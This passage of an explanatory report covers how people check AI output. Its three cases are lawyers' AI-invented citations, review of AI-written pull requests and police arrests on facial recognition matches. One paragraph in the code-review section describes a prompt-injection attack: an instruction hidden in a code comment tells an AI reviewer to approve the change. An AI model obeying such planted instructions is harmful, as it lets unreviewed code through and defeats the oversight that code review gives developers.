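Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less because they have less time and fewer staff, but they may also file more of the briefs or attract more suspicion. To compare error rates, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings and check every citation, whether or not a court had complained.

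### Duties, certificates and fines

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a US federal court already certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this inquiry requires at least reading the cited authorities to confirm that they exist and are valid. This is a sensible minimum because the text of a cited decision is evidence independent of the AI's output.

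Some courts now require more explicit assurances from lawyers. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require that filings include verification that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. In June, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all lawyers but declined to adopt one.

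For lawyers, such a certificate mostly repeats what Rule 11 already requires, and Pfefferkorn expects some to sign and still file invented citations. A certificate could still help if it comes at the moment of filing and makes one named person responsible, which the Illinois firm lacked. It may help self-represented people more, since many have never heard of Rule 11. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a stricter proposal from the law librarian Shay Elbaum, which would make everyone attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. People would then have to find each of those cases before filing, but the copies must come from a real database, because ChatGPT can also write fake opinions.

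Fines have not stopped the errors. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. There might have been more without fines, but the amounts are often small. The median was $3,000 among the 158 lawyer entries that recorded an amount. If a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs ten hours to read 60 cases, skipping the reading saves $3,000. If courts catch one such brief in ten and always impose the median amount, the expected cost of skipping it is $300.

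A suspension or a ruined reputation costs far more than that. But the threat deters only lawyers who think their brief might contain a false citation, and the Louisiana lawyer believed Claude's output was accurate. Overconfident output weakens deterrence in the same way it weakens review.

Judges also tend to punish the response to an error more than the error itself. The Illinois court said that the most serious misconduct came after the lawyers had time to find and disclose the full extent of the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter one. This gives lawyers more reason to admit mistakes quickly than to prevent them.

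### What citation checkers can confirm

Software can do part of the citation checking. CourtListener, a free service of the non-profit Free Law Project, compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. This provides independent evidence, unlike another chatbot's opinion of the brief. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, stresses that the tool confirms only that a case exists. Someone still has to read the case carefully to see whether it supports the claim.

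Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis in which the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 documented errors.

| Error | Share | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | Looking up the citation |
| Real case, wrongly described | 26% | Reading the case |
| False quotation | 20% | Searching the text of the case |

A perfect existence checker would therefore have caught only about half of these errors. It would probably catch a smaller share of all errors, because invented cases are the easiest for courts to notice and so are likely to be overrepresented in the data. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports the Fifth Circuit's February 2026 observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

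A citation checker may also make lawyers less careful about what it doesn't test. If it confirms that all 60 citations in a brief are real, the lawyer may feel that the brief has passed review, much as cited sources made physicians more willing to accept an AI's answer.

AI models have improved. In a test Magesh and colleagues published in 2025, specialised legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, but those tools used models that are now several generations old. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a newer analysis retested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 and found that the latest ones almost never invent academic references. The analysis was not peer reviewed and did not cover case law, but it fits Charlotin's explanation for the falling numbers.

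Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has tested AI-written briefs on real court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A citator, a database that tracks whether later courts have overturned a case, can catch this error. The models also sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief can have these flaws even if all its citations are real and its quotations accurate, so the reviewer has to know the client's case well enough to notice what is missing.

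## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

Programmers can run a piece of code to see whether it does what it should, whereas software can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists but not that the lawyer's argument holds. Most teams also use the older safeguard of having a colleague read the code.

### Pull requests and automated tests

A programmer who wants to change a shared product usually opens a pull request, a proposal that shows every line it would add or remove. Colleagues read the lines, comment and ask for corrections. The code becomes part of the product only when someone with permission approves and merges it. Until then, the pull request is a draft, whether it comes from a person or from an AI agent, which is a system that can edit files and run programs by itself over many steps.

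Opening a pull request usually also starts automated tests. A test runs code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For code that calculates a shop's discounts, a test might use a price of $100 and a discount of 20%, for which the right answer is $80. If the code returns $120, the test fails. This result doesn't depend on how much the team trusts the author or how confidently an AI agent describes its work, so it gives reviewers independent evidence that they can't get from rereading the code.

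Passing tests are independent evidence that the code is right only if someone other than the AI decides the correct result. Suppose a shop wants a discount to apply to one item and the AI applies it to the whole order. If the AI also writes the test, the test will check for the wrong total and the code will pass. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests written by language models mirrored the models' own errors, while human programmers' errors were much more varied. Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so a person still has reason to read the code.

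### How much review AI-written code gets

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By AI agents and people | 4,034 | 12.0% |
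| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People took part in the review of 5,350 pull requests, or 16%. Of the pull requests with any review, AI agents alone handled 59%. (The paper's text puts mixed reviews at 40.34% of the reviewed pull requests, but its counts give 31.1%.)

People probably looked at more than 16% of the pull requests. Maintainers, the people who run a project, can read a pull request and merge it without commenting, which Duma and colleagues count as no review. But a comment doesn't prove anyone examined the code. About 28% of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, and many of the others may have been as brief as "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me).

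In projects with pull requests from both AI agents and humans, people commented on 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. So the data don't show that programmers accept AI code more readily than a colleague's. But a person who writes code by hand normally has to understand it first. If nobody reads an AI agent's pull request, no human may ever have understood the code.

### What developers check in practice

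The developer who asked for AI-written code is often the first person who can check it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee AI agents, and most had found ways to avoid reading everything the agents produced.

Several programmers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary and the function names for anything odd. When the code used technology they didn't know, some trusted the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit" to them.

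A plan or summary written by the agent is not independent evidence about its code. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, but said it sounded so confident that you couldn't tell. Tests are a better basis for approval if someone has checked them. Another developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then treat the code as a black box. The review would still be demanding, because people would have to make sure the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted.

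When a developer asks an agent to fix one problem, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review all of it again.

Some developers did read all the code. One approved it line by line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Others reviewed code for existing products strictly and prototypes more loosely, which seems a sensible way to divide limited attention. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews can't show how common each habit is or how developers handle larger jobs.

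### When output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were opening an average of 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

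The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra code went:

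| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but this was far too few to keep up. They did not give AI-written code less attention than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to be merged after that review.

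The company may not be typical, since it didn't limit its developers' use of AI tools. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that work on AI, also found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written it.

Suppose that one pull request in ten contains a bug, that a review with comments catches 60% of bugs, and that a silent approval catches 10%. In early 2025, human reviewers would have caught 28% of the bugs and missed about seven per 100 pull requests. In April 2026, they would have caught 17% and missed about 26 among the 310. The number of bugs they missed would have grown 3.6-fold, even with no change in the quality of the code or in how well people reviewed when they commented. This calculation leaves out AI reviewers and automated tests, which may have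 caught many of those bugs.

Late in the period, the company began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review. In those cases the AI's code takes effect without a second person's approval, so it is a draft only if the developer who opened the pull request checks it.

### What flat revert rates show

At the company, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in software quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat. So did the share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, often because it broke something.

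Reverts did not jump, as they should have if lighter review had let through a lot of code that failed immediately. This is evidence against a collapse in quality. But teams often fix a bug with new code instead of reverting the old change, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Having fewer people read the code may also mean that fewer notice its flaws.

The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays flat. By April 2026, the increase in AI use went along with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Pull requests that fix bugs grew faster, 2.6-fold, but the researchers can't tell whether these repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old bugs. Developers weren't especially likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, though the researchers could match fixes to earlier changes only roughly.

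Even if quality did hold steady, the company's records can't show why. AI reviewers may have replaced the human ones effectively, the AI may have written better code than people did, or the human reviews may never have caught many bugs. How much human review a company needs depends on which explanation is right.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) measured bugs more directly, by checking how often merged pull requests had introduced one. It compared 2,275 pull requests by AI agents with 2,275 by humans, all from popular projects written in Python. The AI agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

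This is reassuring about the AI code that projects accept, but it is weaker evidence about the code before review. Projects rejected 2,135 (23%) of the 9,428 AI pull requests in the wider dataset, and the bug comparison excludes them. If maintainers rejected the worst ones, their review partly explains the result. AI agents also mostly worked on repetitive, well-defined tasks, where one would expect fewer bugs.

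### How many bugs people and AI reviewers catch

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark to measure how well AI reviewers find bugs. (A "lights-off" factory is one where AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision.) They collected 1,000 human-confirmed bugs from the history of 98 GitHub projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people discovered the other half only afterwards.

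The AI reviewers then got the original pull requests, without being told that there was a bug, and ranked their findings by severity. They scored a success if the bug was among their top five. The best, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9%. Its published rates imply roughly these numbers:

| | AI caught it | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers caught it | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| Human reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 | 500 |
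| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

Human reviewers and the AI together caught 821 of the 1,000 bugs, or 82%. The AI alone caught 72%, so human review added about ten percentage points. The total would have been 86% if the AI's misses had been unrelated to the reviewers', so the two missed the same bugs somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

The human figure is 50% because the benchmark was designed to include equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch bugs. If a project's reviewers caught 80% of bugs and the AI's success rate on each group stayed the same, the AI alone would catch slightly fewer than the reviewers, about 77%, but the two together would catch about 93%. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found.

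The human reviewers were better at spotting code that works but will be hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. AI reviewers did worse when a bug was not visible in the changed lines. This may help explain why their scores fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases at one company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. A colleague who has worked on the product for years may already have that knowledge.

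AI reviewers can also be misled by an author's confidence. In one pull request, the description and a code comment were both wrong about what a condition did, and every model endorsed the faulty condition. Running the code might have exposed the problem, but the AI reviewers spent only 8% of their steps running code and most of the rest reading it.

The 82% comes from combining two separate reviews, and a team may not reach it if people read the AI's comments first. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews shifted expert developers' attention. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find additional serious ones or save time. Having people review the code before they see the AI's comments would keep the two reviews separate, but it takes time that the reviewers at He and colleagues' company didn't have.

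The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms, so it doesn't show how many of the findings Claude Opus 5 listed, about six per pull request, were right. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed instructions can lead models to report errors in correct code. A developer then has to spend time dismissing them, or may break working code by trying to fix it. The pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote many of them, and the results may not apply exactly to bugs in AI-written code.

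### Should AI reviewers replace people?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review most code. AI can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors. A person reading them on a screen is unlikely to find those errors, and checking properly takes too much effort, so the reviewer approves the code because it looks plausible and the tests pass. Monperrus argues that mandatory human review therefore gives a false sense of safety and delays everything the AI produces.

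He therefore proposes that an independent AI agent should review AI-written code. People would step in when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky, for example because it introduces a new architecture or affects regulated code that a named person must answer for. He also points out that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews.

The paper is a position paper without new data, but other research supports parts of it. The silent approvals at the company in He and colleagues' study and the shortcuts that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues are consistent with review becoming a formality. The benchmark also supports Monperrus's claim that human reviewers add less as AI improves. The share of bugs caught by human reviewers that the AI missed fell from 41% with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, to 20% with Claude Opus 5, from July.

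Still, 20% is a lot of bugs to give up, especially as a second AI reviewer may not find them. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57% of the bugs on its own. Pooling its review with those of two other models raised this to 60%, but adding the human reviewers' findings would have raised it to about 75%. This gap is large, though the comparison favours people a little because the pooled AI review was still limited to its top five findings. The size of the human gain also depends on the 50% built into the benchmark.

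A likely reason is that AI models make similar mistakes. Kim et al. (2025), a different team from the aneurysm researchers, compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of more accurate models were more alike. An AI reviewer may therefore overlook the bugs that an AI author tends to write. The New York lawyer who said he had AI programs review his brief three times still filed it with citations to 14 invented cases.

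Monperrus accepts that models can share blind spots and suggests having several of them review the same code. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a model from another company found 57%. However, two reviews by the best outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song, the sole author, could not verify all of the records for the Claude reviews. In the larger benchmark, pooling reviews from three different models worked no better than pooling three reviews by the same model.

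AI review also creates a security problem. An attacker can hide an instruction in a code comment that tells the AI reviewer to approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that there is no complete defence against this and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness.

Another objection is that if bad code exposes customers' data, someone has to answer for it and fix it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they don't reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They want a limited change, an explanation of why the project needs it, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who will look after the code once it is merged. The paper also cites a study by Hora and Robbes, which found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement.

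Holding reviewers accountable gives them a reason to be careful but no extra time. Someone who has to approve twice as much code in the same hours can take the blame for a bug they had no realistic chance of finding. Requiring a signature on every pull request could therefore produce the rubber stamp that Monperrus describes.

Yang and colleagues and Monperrus disagree less than the title of his paper suggests. Both think that AI can handle small changes with little at stake and that people should approve risky ones. To tell these apart, Monperrus would rely partly on the AI reviewer to flag changes when its confidence is low. Like any system that routes cases by confidence, this fails when the AI is confidently wrong. A team can avoid this by deciding in advance which code a person must always read, such as code that handles payments or passwords. Yang and colleagues' results suggest adding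 large pull requests and those that mix several kinds of change, because AI reviewers miss more bugs in them.

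## Police acting on facial recognition matches

Dropping the charges against an innocent person doesn't give back the months they spent in jail. Many US police departments that use facial recognition therefore have a rule that a match is only a lead, and that officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone. Officers who ignore the rule are in practice arresting people on the match alone.

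### What an "85% match" means

A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, a photo of an unknown person, often from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares this with the template of every face in a database. It then lists the most similar faces, often with a score for each.

Officers told Jalil Richardson's wife that he was an "85% match" for a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The score measures only how alike two face templates are, on a scale that the software's maker chooses. It doesn't mean there was an 85% chance that Richardson was the culprit, because that chance also depends on how many other people look like the culprit and whether the culprit is in the database.

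Suppose a database holds 10 million faces and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. Each search then matches about 10 innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds them, there are 11 matches, and each has about a 9% chance of being right. If there is only a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, this falls to about 4.5%. All of these matches could have scores of 85% or more.

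A smaller database produces fewer false matches. With 250,000 faces, roughly the number of mug shots in the system that St. Louis police use, the same error rate gives one false match every four searches. But a small database is also less likely to include the culprit, and if the culprit is missing, every candidate on the list is wrong. Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after a "93% match", makes this point in a lawsuit quoted in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026).

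A blurred or partly hidden face makes the ranking less reliable. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. But police typically use it with poor images and have an officer choose from a list, and nobody has independently tested it that way, Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025). In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men.

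### A lead, not grounds for arrest

The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", as quoted in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU is a civil rights group that represents several of the people in this section. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet also treats a match as a lead that does not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Clearview AI, a large supplier of the software, has customers agree to do further research before relying on a result.

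To find out whether officers follow such rules, The Washington Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to tell whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

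A department counts toward the two-thirds even if it did this only once, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the arrests lacked evidence. The 23 departments may also differ from those that kept poor records or shared none. But the result shows that breaches of the rule are not confined to a few careless departments.

Some officers also described results as more certain than the software had indicated. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a thief. Someone reading only these reports would not have known that the results came from ranked lists of lookalikes.

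In January 2025, The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition matches. By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 since 2019, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. The true number is probably higher, because police and prosecutors rarely disclose that they used the software.

### Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson

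In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of using a fake military ID to withdraw large sums of money there, after facial recognition matched her to a woman in a surveillance video. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that, after the match, the officer in charge seems to have done little more than compare it with her driving licence and social media photos.

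Those photos could confirm that the face in the search results belonged to Lipps, but not that Lipps was the woman in the video, because someone who resembles the culprit in one photo will probably resemble her in three more.

Lipps spent about four months in jail in Tennessee before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer there asked for her bank records, which showed that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She got out on Christmas Eve, but by then she could not pay her bills, and she lost her house, her car and her dog. Fargo's police chief said that "the system isn't perfect" and noted that prosecutors had also thought there was enough evidence to charge her.

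The Jacksonville case began in April 2025, when a man discovered that the car he had bought from a stranger in a supermarket car park was stolen. Investigators ran footage from the car park through facial recognition, which returned a match to Richardson, who lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer then picked Richardson out of a photo line-up. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and, by Reason's account, another 53 in Jacksonville. His time cards showed he had been at work when the thief sold the car, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

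The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says one cannot assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was the line-up.

The time cards and bank records were independent evidence that existed before the arrests. A call to Richardson's employer might have taken ten minutes and saved him 86 days in jail. In other cases, police could have noticed the problem without making a call. The table draws on The Washington Post, WUSF and a list of cases by Yu and Wessler of the ACLU.

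| Person arrested | What pointed to someone else |
|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | Tattoos covering both arms |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, New York | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprints from the scene |
| Robert Dillon, Florida | No trace of his car near the scene in a licence plate database, and a large facial scar |

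Police need independent evidence even when the software matches a face correctly. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque because he appeared in a bank's security video. The man in the video was Vernau, but he was cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a man whose photos a stranger had sent to an undercover officer posing as a child. Facial recognition correctly identified the man in the photos, and deputies arrested him instead of the person who had sent them.

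### Comparing the same two faces again

Many officers check a match by comparing the two photos themselves. This was the only confirmation police had when they sought the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. The check is less independent than it feels, because the software has already searched the database for people who look like the culprit, so an innocent person on its list will look like the culprit to a detective too.

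In 2015, White and colleagues measured how hard it is to check facial recognition matches, using software that screens passport applications for fraud. The software picked out the most similar faces from a large set of passport photos, and participants had to find the person in the probe image or decide that the person wasn't there. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, so training can help, but most detectives are not facial examiners.

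Knowing the software's decision also affects how people judge faces. In 2020, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin had 376 volunteers rate how similar the two faces in each pair were. Some volunteers also saw an earlier decision about whether the photos showed the same person, and they rated the faces as more alike when the pair was labelled a match. They were still as good at telling matching pairs from different ones, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match.

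The label had about the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person. The trials that gave doctors wrong AI diagnoses did not include this comparison. For faces, at least, the problem seems to be seeing anyone's verdict first, so replacing the software with a colleague would not solve it. A department could instead give a second officer the probe image and several similar faces without revealing which one the software ranked first. That would remove the label's influence, but the officer might still pick the closest lookalike.

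The order of a list can also mislead experts. The Washington Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the print was near the top of a computer's list.

Specialists can make the same mistake with faces. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, reviewed hundreds of possible matches for a man who had stolen watches from a shop and chose Robert Williams. She later testified that she "loved" his facial hair pattern, the thickness of his lips and other details. Detroit police arrested Williams, who was innocent, in 2020, partly because of her finding. An examiner choosing from hundreds of lookalikes has a good chance of finding one whose lips and beard fit. The Michigan State Police said it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads, so Coulson's comparison was not meant to be the final check.

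### Line-ups built around a match

A photo line-up does not independently confirm a facial recognition match, even though the witness saw the culprit in person and may never have heard of the match. The line-up usually contains the suspect and five "fillers", photos of people whom police know to be innocent. The software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit, while police choose the fillers for resembling the suspect, so an innocent suspect is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells told The Washington Post. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

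The earlier example, in which a match had a 1 in 11 chance of being right, shows how little such a line-up adds. The figures in the table's second and third columns are invented for illustration. The chance in the last column is the culprit's percentage divided by the sum of that percentage and ten times the lookalike's, because there are ten innocent matches for each right one.

| Evidence added to the match | How often the culprit would fit it | How often an innocent lookalike would fit it | Chance that the match is right |
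|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9% |
| A witness picks the person's photo | 80% | 60% | 12% |
| Phone records show the person near the scene | 80% | 1% | 89% |

A witness who identifies the matched person as the thief barely raises the odds that the match is correct, because the witness would often identify a lookalike too. Phone records placing that person near the theft raise the odds much more, because looking like the thief doesn't make someone more likely to have been nearby.

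Police can undermine a line-up by steering the witness. In St. Louis, two men beat a security guard so badly that he remembered almost nothing. Months later, police ran a blurry image of a hooded man in a surgical mask through facial recognition. The search returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin. Police then showed the guard six photos. He first put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man, but a detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. The guard's statement was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification. The lead detective said in court that he did not consider this a reliable way to identify a suspect.

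### What the judge doesn't see

A judge who approves an arrest warrant is another reviewer, but knows only what the police put in the application. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon, alleges that the officer left out the poor quality of the probe image, the licence plate search, Dillon's denial and his physical differences from the culprit. A witness had also described the culprit as a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from Dillon's home. If these allegations are true, the judge had no realistic chance of catching the error.

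People can also lose track of where a match came from as it passes between them. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the culprit to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that Williams had been identified with "facial recognition software". Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. Those police could easily have mistaken one unverified match for two pieces of evidence.

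### Stronger rules in Detroit and Kentucky

Detroit already had a lead-only rule in 2019, but it did not prevent Robert Williams's arrest in 2020 or Woodruff's in 2023. In a settlement announced in June 2024, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must find independent evidence about an AI-identified suspect before they ask for an arrest warrant. A line-up based on the match is not enough. Yu and Wessler note that Indiana has a similar protection in state law.

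The new rule is better because it specifies what kind of checking counts. Under the old policy, officers only had to investigate further, and a line-up could count as further investigation.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky addressed arrests based only on a facial recognition match, in a case that Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes in Spanish. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's face through facial recognition and concluded that he was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Osorio's lawsuit alleges that the two men had different head shapes, hair and features. Kilmer's sworn complaint mentioned "investigative tools" but not facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025, and he stayed in jail until 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the case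 in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer had argued that no earlier case prohibited what he did. Meredith answered that any reasonable officer would have known better, and compared unquestioning trust in the software to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, whom to arrest.

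The ruling makes it riskier for a detective to skip the check, since an officer who does may be held personally liable. But it came at an early stage, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win immunity if the evidence supports him.

The Kentucky ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. Woodruff's lawsuit failed in August 2025, although police admitted that they had arrested the wrong woman. *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that the judge found no proof that the officer had lacked probable cause. The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff's photo from a line-up that police put together after the facial recognition search. A detective outside Detroit might therefore satisfy the ruling by adding a line-up that provides almost no further evidence, which Detroit's rule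 no longer allows.

Police who skip independent evidence can also lose a case against someone who may be guilty. In a Cleveland murder investigation, detectives used a match to get a search warrant for a suspect's home, where they found a gun. They had not told the judge that they had used facial recognition or that it had also returned other people. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that another judge likened the match to an anonymous tip and threw out the evidence. Prosecutors appealed.

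### How often the check works

Police argue that matches help them solve cases that would otherwise go unsolved. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, investigators used facial recognition but also gathered phone location data and social media posts. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. A match is supposed to be used this way, as a lead to check against other evidence, since a suspect's phone records can show that the match is wrong. The Jacksonville sheriff's office calls the software "just one tool in a large toolbox", and the sheriff has said he would probably throw out an investigator who offered only a match as probable cause.

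Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames police rather than the software. This is partly fair, because officers ignored evidence that would have cleared most of these misidentified people. But the software supplies the lookalikes that make a visual check so unreliable, so police would still need other evidence even with a more accurate product. The ACLU thinks police have shown that they can't be trusted to find that evidence, and wants strict limits or bans. More than 20 US jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition.

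Nobody knows how often officers catch a wrong match. By mid-2024, police had run about two million searches with Clearview alone. New York police used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2017 and 2019, but Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* notes that the details remain confidential. Dividing 15 wrongful arrests by millions of searches would give a tiny but meaningless error rate, because many searches never lead to an arrest and many wrongful arrests may never come to light. Like the database of invented citations, the 15 cases can't show how often errors are caught, because a detective who rules out a match after one phone call leaves no public record.

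Departments could learn more by logging every search, including those that produced no useful leads, and recording what evidence confirmed or ruled out each candidate. They could also test their detectives on solved cases, removing the culprit's photos from the database before the search. Every candidate would then be innocent of the crime, and the department could count how many its detectives would have arrested.

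## Child-abuse hotline staff shown miscalculated risk scores

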